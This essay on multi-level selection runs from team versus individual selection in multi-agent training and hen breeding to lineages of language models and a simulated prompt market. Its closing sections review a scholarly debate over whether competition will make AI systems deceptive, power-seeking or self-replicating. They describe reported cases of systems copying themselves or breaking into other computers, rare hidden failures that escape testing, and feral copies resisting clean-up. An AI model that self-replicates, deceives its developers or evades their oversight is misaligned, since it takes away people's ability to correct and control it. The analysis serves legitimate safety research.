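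A team that stays together is easier to mistake for one that reproduces. If the program occasionally replaces the team's weakest member, all five original members may eventually be gone, but the team has only persisted, like a herd in which animals die and others are born. If the program also deletes the worst teams without replacing them, it acts as a sieve on teams.

When the program instead copies whole teams, it overwrites all five checkpoints of a weak team with those of a strong one, so teams vary, resemble their parents and leave different numbers of daughters. A daughter team can also inherit a trait that no single agent has. In Cleanup, for example, a team may do well because two members clean while three pick apples. Copying all five together preserves this combination, whereas reshuffling agents among teams may put five pickers in one team.

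### Where the members of a new group come from

Many arrangements fall between reshuffling and exact copying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every model of group selection before 1978 used a "migrant pool", in which members of all groups mix in a common pool and new groups form from it at random. Montgomery Slatkin and Michael Wade then studied "propagules", sets of founders from the same parent group. They found that propagules preserve much more of the genetic difference between groups, which makes group selection effective under a wider range of conditions.

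Suppose half of a population's teams have eight restrained agents out of ten and the other half have two. If the program fills new teams of ten from a common pool, each gets five restrained agents on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 due to chance. If it instead fills each new team with copies of random members of a single old team, the new teams average eight restrained agents when the old team had eight, and two when it had two. The standard deviation across all the new teams is about 3.3, so later selection between teams has more variation to act on.

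Teams can still matter when new teams are drawn from a common pool. If only the restrained teams contribute to the pool, 80 percent of the agents in it are restrained, and new teams average eight restrained agents. The population has changed because some teams did better than others, even though no new team has a particular parent team.

### Robots in uniform and mixed teams

In the robot experiment described earlier, Waibel and colleagues compared breeding by individual points with breeding by team points. They tested both methods in uniform teams, whose ten robots had the same neural network, and in mixed teams, whose robots had different ones. The program chose robots or teams with probability proportional to their scores.

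To make a uniform team, the program produced one new genome (a string of bits that encodes a network's weights) and cloned it nine times. To make a mixed team, it chose parents separately for each of the ten places. Under team selection, it picked two old teams for each place and took a random member from each, so one new mixed team could descend from as many as 20 old teams. Only the uniform teams had anything like daughter teams. High-scoring mixed teams left more descendants, but these were individual robots scattered among new teams, as in a migrant pool.

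One of the three tasks used only small tokens, another used only large tokens, which take two robots to move, and the third used both.

| Tokens | Highest team scores | Effect of the selection rule in mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Small only | mixed teams, chosen by own points | own points gave better teams |
| Large only | uniform teams, under either rule | no significant difference |
| Both | uniform teams, under either rule | similar totals, but from different tokens |

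When all the tokens were large, every member of a team received a point for each token. Each robot's points were therefore a tenth of its team's total, so the two rules were equivalent. The best uniform teams scored up to 70 percent higher than the mixed ones.

The comparison between uniform and mixed teams was unfair at first because, with 100 teams of ten, a mixed population contained 1,000 different networks per generation and a uniform population only 100, though each of those 100 was tested ten times as often. When Waibel and colleagues corrected for this difference, the mixed teams lost their lead on small tokens. Mixed teams selected by their total scores still did worse than all the others.

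For the two tasks with large tokens, Waibel and colleagues then gave the points only to the two robots that moved the token. Choosing mixed-team robots by their own points now produced better teams than choosing them by team totals. Uniform teams still did better than both, possibly because a robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine different partners, who change every generation.

In uniform teams, it made no difference whether the program selected by team score or by individual score. Suppose a team earns 3 percent of all the points in the population. Under team selection, its network has a 3 percent chance of being the next parent. Under individual selection, its ten robots may have different chances, but they all carry the same network and their chances add up to 3 percent. A rule that breeds only from the top scorers could make the network's chance differ between the two methods,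 but Waibel and colleagues found no difference when they bred from the best 30 percent.

So the way the program built teams affected their performance more than the level at which it scored them. A uniform team comes from a single genome, the narrowest possible bottleneck, and its members can't compete with one another to pass on different genomes. But none of the tasks rewarded robots for specializing in different roles, and mixed teams might do better on tasks that do.

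### Hens bred by the cage

Animal breeders have faced the same choice. A hen in a crowded cage may lay many eggs partly because she pecks the others away from the food, so breeding from the best individual layers can make the flock more aggressive. In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), the geneticist William Muir reported an experiment that avoided this by caging each cock's daughters together and keeping or rejecting each family as a group.

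Annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to about 9 percent in the third. Over the experiment, eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Muir also kept a line of unselected hens, but in single-bird cages. Without unselected hens in crowded cages, it is hard to say how much of the sudden fall in deaths came from selection rather than other changes between the generations.

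Muir bred from the families he kept and put their daughters into new family cages, whereas a program can copy a whole team. Cage-mates were at least half-sisters, so a hen that harmed her neighbours harmed birds that shared many of her genes. A biologist could therefore describe the experiment as selection among families or as selection on individual hens for their effects on relatives.

### Heredity between groups can evolve

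New groups don't have to resemble their parents from the start. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical model of collectives of red and blue cells. The cells multiply within each collective, and new collectives start from small samples of old ones. The model removes collectives that are far from an equal mix of red and blue cells and replaces them with offspring of the others.

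At first, offspring collectives inherit their parents' mix of colours poorly. Ten cells drawn at random from an evenly mixed collective include exactly five of each colour only about a quarter of the time, and if one colour grows faster, it takes over. But the cells' growth rates and their effects on one another can mutate. Over many generations in the model, the cells evolve interactions that restore an even mix as the collective grows, even when the founding sample is lopsided. Offspring collectives then reliably resemble their parents. Doulcier and colleagues compare this correction during growth to the development of an organism.

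The same could happen to teams of agents. Suppose a program founds each new Cleanup team with two agents from a successful team and copies them to fill the other places. If agents have fixed roles, both founders may be pickers, and the new team will never clean the water. Agents that clean whenever too few others are cleaning would avoid this problem, because almost any two of them could found a good team. Selection among teams would favour this flexibility, and successful teams would then produce successful new teams more reliably. Individual learning could also produce the flexibility, so a researcher would need the log of parents and offspring to tell how it arose.

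### Two statistical tests

In most training runs, agents differ both in their own traits and in the teams they belong to. Biologists have two standard methods for dividing selection between the individual and the group.

The multi-level Price equation splits the covariance between fitness and a trait into a part within teams and a part between them. For teams of equal size,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) = E[\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{team}}(w, z)] + \mathrm{Cov}(W, Z)$$

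Here $w$ is an agent's fitness, $z$ is its trait, and $W$ and $Z$ are the team averages of $w$ and $z$. The term with $E$ is the covariance inside each team, averaged over the teams. *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection* (Wade, 1985) used this kind of split to show how the four processes in its title are related.

Contextual analysis instead fits a regression that predicts an agent's fitness from its own trait and its team's average:

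$$w = a + b\,z + c\,Z$$

If $c$ is not zero, agents with the same trait have different fitness in different teams, and the method counts this as selection between teams.

Suppose one team's two agents have skills of 1 and 3, and another team's have skills of 3 and 5. The table shows what each method gives under three rules for the number of copies an agent leaves.

| Copies an agent leaves | Price, within teams | Price, between teams | Own coefficient $b$ | Team coefficient $c$ |
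|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its skill | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 + its skill − its team's average | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Its team's average skill | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the number of copies depends only on an agent's own skill, the total covariance is 2, and the Price equation assigns half of it to teams because one team happens to contain better agents. But teammates have no effect on one another, so the result would be the same if the agents played alone and the teams were only labels. Contextual analysis correctly gives the team a coefficient of 0.

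Under the rule in the middle row, each team leaves six copies, two from the weaker agent and four from the stronger. This is soft selection, in which individuals compete within their group for a fixed number of places. A training program would do something similar if it always replaced a team's worst member with a copy of its best. The Price equation shows no selection between teams, which seems right because both leave the same number of copies. But contextual analysis gives the team a coefficient of −1, because an agent with a skill of 3 leaves four copies in the weak team and only two in the strong one.

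The biologist Charles Goodnight defends this result, arguing that selection between groups is real in such cases and exactly cancels the differences that selection within groups would otherwise create. Krupp objects that the fixed number of places already explains why the groups have equal fitness.

In teams of two, the same rule needs no team average: it is 3 plus half the difference between an agent's skill and its partner's. This suggests that the coefficient of −1 reflects competition between partners. A regression that holds the team's average constant can hide this, because among agents whose teams have the same average, the more skilled ones must have less skilled partners.

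When each member leaves copies in proportion to its team's average skill, both methods assign all of the selection to teams. This is roughly the case when a program picks teams by their totals and then draws parents at random from the chosen teams.

Contextual analysis can also miss selection between groups. In a case that Okasha devised and Krupp retells, the group is an organism carrying two copies of a gene, each of type A or B. AA organisms pass on 16 gene copies, AB organisms 12 and BB organisms 8. An equal split in AB organisms would give A and B 6 copies each, but meiotic drive gives A 8 and B 4. A's larger share exactly makes up for the smaller total, so an A leaves 8 copies and a B leaves 4, whatever its partner. The regression therefore shows no effect of the organism, although organisms with more As reproduce more.

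Fitness follows the same pattern in this case as when copies depend only on an agent's own skill. It depends on an individual's own type and not on its partner's. Yet there is selection between groups of the organisms and none between groups of the skilled agents, so no calculation based only on the fitness of each type in each group can get both cases right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise concludes that neither method works for every kind of selection, although contextual analysis may be better in most multi-level cases.

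### One process, two descriptions

Perhaps there is no fact about the level of selection for these methods to discover. In *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002) show that two descriptions of the same population can contain exactly the same information. They consider individuals of types A and B that form groups of size $n$, reproduce by copying, and then disperse, much as agents do when a program reshuffles teams.

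One description treats the group as part of an individual's environment. It lists $\alpha_i$, the number of copies that an A leaves in a group with $i$ As, and $\beta_i$, the number that a B leaves in the same group. The other description treats the group as something with its own fitness. It lists the group's total output, $\pi_i$, and the fraction of the output that consists of As, $\phi_i$. The two are related by

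$$\pi_i = i\alpha_i + (n-i)\beta_i, \qquad \phi_i = \frac{i\alpha_i}{\pi_i}$$

Conversely, the totals and fractions determine $\alpha_i = \phi_i\pi_i/i$ and $\beta_i = (1-\phi_i)\pi_i/(n-i)$, so both descriptions make the same predictions.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith argue that switching between the descriptions is useful because each makes different facts easy to see. Two of their games illustrate this. In the prisoner's dilemma, A cooperates and B defects. In the other, two people ride a tandem bicycle and share a $20 prize if they finish in time. An A has spent a dollar on special shoes and a B has not. The chance of winning is zero if neither rider has the shoes, 50 percent if one does and 100 percent if both do.

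| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Tandem bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Two Bs | 1 each (total 2) | 0 each (total 0) |
| One of each | A gets 0, B gets 5 (total 5) | A gets 4, B gets 5 (total 9) |
| Two As | 3 each (total 6) | 9 each (total 18) |

In both games, B does better than A within a mixed pair, while pairs with more As have higher totals, so the group description makes the games look alike. But if payoffs determine the number of offspring and partners meet at random, B takes over in the prisoner's dilemma and A takes over in the bicycle game.

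The individual description shows why. In the prisoner's dilemma, an individual whose partner is a B gets 0 as an A and 1 as a B. If the partner is an A, it gets 3 as an A and 5 as a B, so being a B is always better. On the bicycle, an individual whose partner is a B gets 4 as an A and 0 as a B. If the partner is an A, it gets 9 as an A and 5 as a B, so being an A is always better, even though an A in a mixed pair earns less than its partner.

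The orchard can resemble either game. In the earlier example, leaving the last apple in a patch brought a team of five only two apples, so restraint died out under random matching, as cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma. If leaving the apple brings the team seven, the agent that leaves it gets 1.4 apples instead of the 1 it would get by taking it. Restraint then spreads, even though greedy agents outscore restrained ones by one apple in every mixed team.

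These predictions change when partners don't meet at random. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith discuss a parasitic worm that lives in sheep and cattle and passes through snails and ants. In an infected ant, one worm may enter the brain and make the ant climb to the tip of a grass blade, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The other worms reach their next host, but the one in the brain dies.

In their simplified model, a snail picks up three worms at random, each worm doubles, and an ant swallows all six. If the six were a random sample, a rare self-sacrificing worm would usually be the only one of its type in its ant, and it would die in the ant's brain without offspring. But because each worm doubles, it always has a twin. One of the pair dies and the other survives, so their average success is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for worms in an ant where none enters the brain. The self-sacrificing type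 can therefore spread when rare, though it never takes over completely. Filling a team with several copies of the same agent should have a similar effect, because a restrained agent's copies then benefit from its restraint.

Switching between descriptions requires definite groups. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, argues that multi-level terms do not properly describe populations in which individuals interact only with their neighbours, even though altruism can evolve in them. If agents stand in a ring and each plays with those on either side, every agent has a different set of partners, so there are no separate teams to assign totals to.

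### Whose score decides

Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson defended group selection in *Unto Others* (1998). Kerr and Godfrey-Smith present them as holding that an individual description can predict how altruism evolves, but only a multi-level description captures the causes. Sober and Wilson have since denied holding such a sweeping view. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith deliberately leave the question of causes aside, so their equations don't settle it.

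Krupp adapts a proposal by Okasha and argues that selection acts at the level whose fitness a trait directly affects. Krupp compares group members to a ship's crew. Some sailors may thrive while others die, and these differences are at the individual level. But whether the ship reaches harbour affects the whole crew in the same way, so a trait that keeps the ship afloat acts through the ship's fitness.

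Krupp doesn't treat a group's average trait as a cause, because it is only a number calculated from the members. Something must tie the members' fates together. Even a simple mass of identical cells can qualify, as an animal can. By this standard, a team that lasts for one episode could qualify if the program gives all its members the same chance of being copied, though it would still leave no daughter teams.

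For trained agents, a researcher can often read the relevant causes from the code. Suppose the four agents with skills of 1, 3, 3 and 5 collect as many apples as their skill. In program P, agents keep their own apples but are copied in proportion to their team's average. In program Q, teammates share their apples equally during the game, and agents are copied in proportion to their own returns. The agents' fitnesses are 2, 2, 4 and 4 in both programs, so the Price equation, contextual analysis and both of Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's descriptions give the same results for P as for Q.

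However, teammates are equally fit in P because of the copying rule, and in Q because they share. If a researcher changed program P to copy by individual return, the fitnesses would become 1, 3, 3 and 5, and skilled agents would gain an advantage over their teammates. Program Q already copies by individual return, so its teammates would stay equal for as long as they kept sharing. An agent in Q that learned to keep its own apples would gain an advantage over its partner, but hoarding gives an agent in P no such advantage.

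## Can a whole population or a line of released models be selected?

An ordinary training run contains only one population. Selection may act strongly on the agents inside it, and the population persists and changes as they are replaced. But it has no other populations to compete with and doesn't reproduce, so it doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

Running several populations side by side adds variation but no reproduction. McKee and colleagues compared several populations, but no later population descended from the ones that harvested most. If they had kept the best population and deleted the others, they would have filtered the populations without any of them reproducing.

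### Starting new runs from the best populations

Populations can have offspring if researchers start new runs from old ones. Suppose a researcher trains ten populations in the orchard, drops the three that harvest least, and starts three new runs with copies of all the agents in the three that harvest most. The populations differ, the new ones resemble those they came from, and the populations that harvest most leave the most descendants. Selection then acts on populations, even if the researcher never compares one agent with another.

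Selection within each population may oppose selection between populations, and it works faster because a program can copy agents many times during a run, while the researcher copies populations only at the end. Suppose agents start a run leaving the last apple in a patch with probability 0.5, and copying by individual return lowers the average probability by 0.01 in each of 20 rounds, to 0.3. Choosing the best populations then raises the average by 0.1. If the next run begins with the final agents from these populations, it starts at 0.4, so restraint declines from run to run.

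The researcher could instead go back to saved checkpoints and copy the agents that the best populations started with. If choosing among these also raises the average by 0.1, the new runs start at 0.6. The loss of restraint during a run no longer affects later runs.

Moving agents between populations is migration and doesn't give a population offspring. For example, when Kumar and colleagues moved the best constitutions between their three populations, good constitutions spread, but no population replaced another.

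### Species as units

Palaeontologists have debated a similar question about species. In 1999 Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Lloyd argued that a species can be a Darwinian individual. Such an individual must have a beginning, an end and enough stability to remain recognizable. It must also reproduce, pass on its traits, differ from others of its kind, and interact with its environment in a way that affects how much it reproduces. A species begins when it splits from another, ends when it dies out, and reproduces by splitting again.

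Sea snails are a standard example of selection among species. The larvae of some species drift for weeks, while those of others settle near their parents. Local populations of the species that settle nearby mix less, so they become isolated more easily and form new species more often. This is a likely reason such species became more common in some groups of fossil snails, whether or not staying near home helped any individual snail.

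The palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba would not count this as species selection, because the way a larva develops is a trait of the individual snail. She reserved the term for selection on traits that only a species can have. Gould and Lloyd required only that a trait affect how often species split or die out, at whatever level the trait occurs.

The same disagreement arises over populations of agents. Suppose researchers start more runs from populations with a wide range of strategies, because those populations cope better with new maps. No single agent has a range of strategies, so both standards count this as selection of populations. If the researchers instead favour populations whose members navigate well, the trait belongs to the agents, and only Gould and Lloyd's standard counts this as selection of populations.

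Gould and Lloyd also observed that organisms largely prevent their parts from competing with one another, whereas species don't. A population in population-based training is like a species in this respect, because its members constantly compete for slots. The geneticist Ronald Fisher thought selection among species had to be weak because species are far fewer than organisms and turn over much more slowly. The problem is even worse for populations of agents. A project with ten runs has only ten populations to select among, so luck may decide much of the outcome.

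### How a released model leaves descendants

Developers of language models routinely build new models from old ones, using several methods that differ in what the new model inherits.

| Method | What the new model inherits | Number of parents |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | weights, altered by further training | one |
| Distillation | behaviour, learned from another model's outputs | one or more |
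| Merging | a combination of weights | two or more |
| Retraining from scratch | data, design and training settings | often unclear |

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data. In distillation, a new, usually smaller model learns to reproduce an older model's outputs, so it can inherit behaviour without inheriting weights. Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them. Developers who retrain from scratch begin with random weights but reuse much of what went into earlier models.

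All four methods can make a new model resemble an old one, which is all that Lewontin's conditions require of inheritance. But they also complicate ancestry, because one model may inherit weights from its predecessor, behaviour from a larger model and design ideas from a rival company's publications.

Inheritance between models can also be Lamarckian, meaning that a model passes on what it learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of inheritance from "Darwinian" selection among existing models, but both happen when a developer fine-tunes the better of two models.

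A model's fitness is the expected number of later models that developers build from it. This may differ greatly from the model's number of users, because use contributes to fitness only if it affects which models developers build on. A popular model may run in thousands of places at once, but these temporary copies leave no descendants, and the line ends if the model's owner abandons it. A little-used model may leave many descendants if anyone can download its weights.

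Like a species, a released model is spread over many places, and its copies interact with different users. The model still functions as one interactor if a company withdraws it everywhere because of its overall record. Once people have downloaded the weights, no single decision can withdraw every copy.

### Small models bred by recipe

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats whole trained models and their lineages as the things that evolve. Gradient descent within one training run is development on this view, and selection occurs when developers choose which models to build on. The model ecosystem is then a Darwinian population if, over some period:

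- descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, design, data or training recipe;
- lineages differ, through such inherited changes, in which states of the world they can tell apart;
- more successful lineages are more likely to become the basis for further models;
- success depends on how the whole model performs across its range of tasks.

Predicting how the population will evolve requires stronger assumptions. A model's fitness must depend only on its own performance, not on which other models are present. The tests must stay roughly the same, and a model's chance of becoming a parent must be proportional to its fitness. Under these assumptions, selection pushes lineages towards learning the distinctions that the tests reward, even when ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to learn them.

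Dalla Riva tested this with very small language models trained on Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. Each model inherited a "recipe trait" between 0 and 1, which set how much of its training text was code with the brackets left in. At 0, it was trained on the same code with all the brackets removed. The models were trained only to predict the next piece of text, and nothing in the text labelled code as valid or invalid.

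The evaluation measured how much better a model predicted valid code than code with scrambled brackets. The difference was −0.002 when the recipe trait was 0, 0.46 when it was 0.1, and 0.78 when it was 1. The program then used this evaluation to breed a population of models, and the mean recipe trait rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations.

A single rising curve could be due to drift, but the mean also rose in a second task, from 0.46 to 0.92. In that task, the recipe trait controlled how often the training text included a label saying whether the brackets balanced. The second task was less informative because those labels were the answers being tested in the evaluation. In both tasks, the inherited number spread through its effect on what models learned, as a learning rate can in population-based training.

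Dalla Riva doubts that commercial markets meet the stronger assumptions, which he considers more plausible for his laboratory populations. He doesn't worry much about engineers designing improvements deliberately or borrowing them from other companies, since this may only speed up progress towards the same target. It is more serious if the tests change quickly, if engineers change what counts as success, or if a model's fitness depends strongly on its rivals. For example, a model that sells because it is the only cheap one may lose its advantage as soon as others copy it.

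### A market in which prompts go bankrupt

A simulated market shows the effects of competition more directly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

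In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the other, accuracy didn't affect an agent's balance, but each token the agent wrote (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. An agent that kept using the starting average of 309 tokens per answer would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

The program replaced bankrupt agents with new ones. A language model created each new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral version without money, the program removed two agents at random each round and chose parents at random. Each version ran ten times.

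| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lines left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The agents had no memory, got no feedback and never learned how the market worked, so they could not have planned any of this. Accuracy also rose under random replacement, perhaps because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, although the rise wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy in the token market therefore fell despite a possible bias towards higher accuracy, which makes selection a convincing explanation.

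The family trees support this. The token market replaced about as many agents per round as the neutral version, but in eight of its ten populations, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This happened in none of the neutral populations.

Selection acted on prompts within each market. The populations were not units of selection, because no run seeded another. Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run as a single data point in their statistics because agents within a run are related.

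Accuracy collapsed in the token market although the rule neither rewarded nor punished it. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, and the correlation between accuracy and token count was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The researchers chose arithmetic because they expected this link. In a real market, a company might discover such a link only after customers had selected for the wrong trait.

### Will competition make AI systems selfish?

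The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that advanced AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. There will be many different systems, later ones will keep features of earlier ones, and some will spread more than others. He expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals, and he thinks the systems that help them win will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. In nature, kinship and the exchange of favours can make selfishness a disadvantage, but Hendrycks doubts that either would restrain systems far more capable than people.

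Two years later, in *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accepted that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions but rejected the conclusion. Using Godfrey-Smith's framework, they argued that the process is far from a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution. Engineers can foresee some effects of a change, take large steps instead of small ones, and borrow from other lineages. Above all, people decide which systems to keep, as breeders do with domestic animals. Many dog breeds are gentle because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding.

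Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction, so a domesticated system need not be safe. For example, an army could breed AI systems to kill. Systems that began copying themselves without supervision would be like domestic animals that had gone feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous.

They also point out that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents, and nuclear power became safer under strict regulation. They concede that AI has more uses than aircraft or reactors and that engineers understand its inner workings less well. They think these differences make AI harder to control but don't make the selection of AI systems blind.

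Müller, Steels and Szathmáry revived the dispute in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They argue that current trends may soon produce AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution, and that such systems could be dangerous well before they exceed human intelligence.

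One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such systems have produced parasites and arms races that nobody designed. Another of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Boudry objects to this example because people chose the coding tests that decide which agents become parents.

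### Disagreements about words

All three positions accept that selection by people can satisfy Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich reply that he uses a broad definition of selection to show that it will occur, but then predicts selfishness from what blind selection does in nature. This criticism is sound, because Muir's hens became less harmful to one another when he selected whole families, even though the process satisfied the same conditions as selection in the wild.

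But breeders don't always get what they want. Breeding from the individual hens that lay the most eggs can produce aggressive birds, and Boudry and Friederich mention potatoes that turned poisonous during breeding. So Lewontin's conditions alone aren't enough for Hendrycks to infer selfishness, though his critics can't rule it out just because no one selects for it.

The word "selfish" is also ambiguous. Boudry and Friederich apply it, in the literal sense, to a system that has its own survival as an unconditional goal. Müller and colleagues also use it for traits that help a system spread, and ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to be stronger. Boudry finds this usage redundant because the breeders' wishes already explain the result. If a chatbot spreads by making its users dependent, the choice of definition doesn't change how far it spreads, but the chatbot would be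 selfish only in the broader sense. In the narrower sense, it would be a harmful product that makes money for its owner.

Much of the argument about open weights is also about terminology. Müller and colleagues say that when many users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify models, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry calls it breeding by many breeders, and notes that thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a central plan. Both descriptions fit, because each user may choose deliberately while nobody chooses the overall result, as in the simulated market, where the designers set a price and accuracy collapsed anyway.

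Another difference is how much selection has to explain. Boudry and Friederich say that an account of deceptive AI is Darwinian only if deceptiveness builds up over many generations. This is a reasonable requirement for a paradigm case, but Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from. Training might produce a deceptive model in a single step, and selection could then spread the trait if developers built more models from that one than from its honest rivals.

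### Disagreements about facts

The central factual question is whether selecting for ability also makes systems harder to control. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of AI select for cognitive ability, which lets people control other species, while breeders of animals and crops select for traits that don't affect human control, such as fur colour or the size of a corn stalk. Boudry replies that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are weak evidence because a better one still only chooses moves. A better test would follow several lines of general-purpose models and measure whether those selected for ability resist correction more than those selected at random.

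Boudry expects deceptive systems to have few descendants because companies retrain them, but this applies only to deception that companies notice. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, stress that developers must judge complex systems by their behaviour, which can hide rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, and developers test it on 10,000. They have about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure, so they will nearly always rate the model as highly as one that never fails. Over ten million real tasks, it would fail about ten times.

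The two sides also disagree about how close AI systems are to reproducing without supervision. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They say this isn't yet a result of evolution but could allow evolution to begin. Selection would also require the copies to have heritable differences that affect how well they spread. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) states that current models already meet the conditions for evolution, but it counts models that people reuse and refine, which Boudry would call domesticated.

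Both sides agree that feral systems would be hard to eradicate. Suppose a million copies are loose, and 100 of them are resistant to a clean-up that removes 99 percent of ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. The resistant share rises from 0.01 percent to about 0.5 percent after one clean-up, 20 percent after a second and over 90 percent after a third. If the copies can't reproduce, the clean-ups only sieve the existing copies, and about 14 are left after the third. If the copies multiply between clean-ups, the population recovers, and most of it is then resistant.

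Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. Müller and colleagues reply that when society could collapse, governments should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. People who accept the same estimate of the danger could still disagree about whether governments should do this, because the answer depends on how much risk to tolerate.

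The practical proposals differ less than the predictions. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *Evolvable AI* calls for people to keep complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents should probably be illegal. In a letter to the same journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They suggest assessing the whole system in which a model operates, since a model that can't evolve by itself might do so once other software can copy it, alter it and keep the versions that spread.
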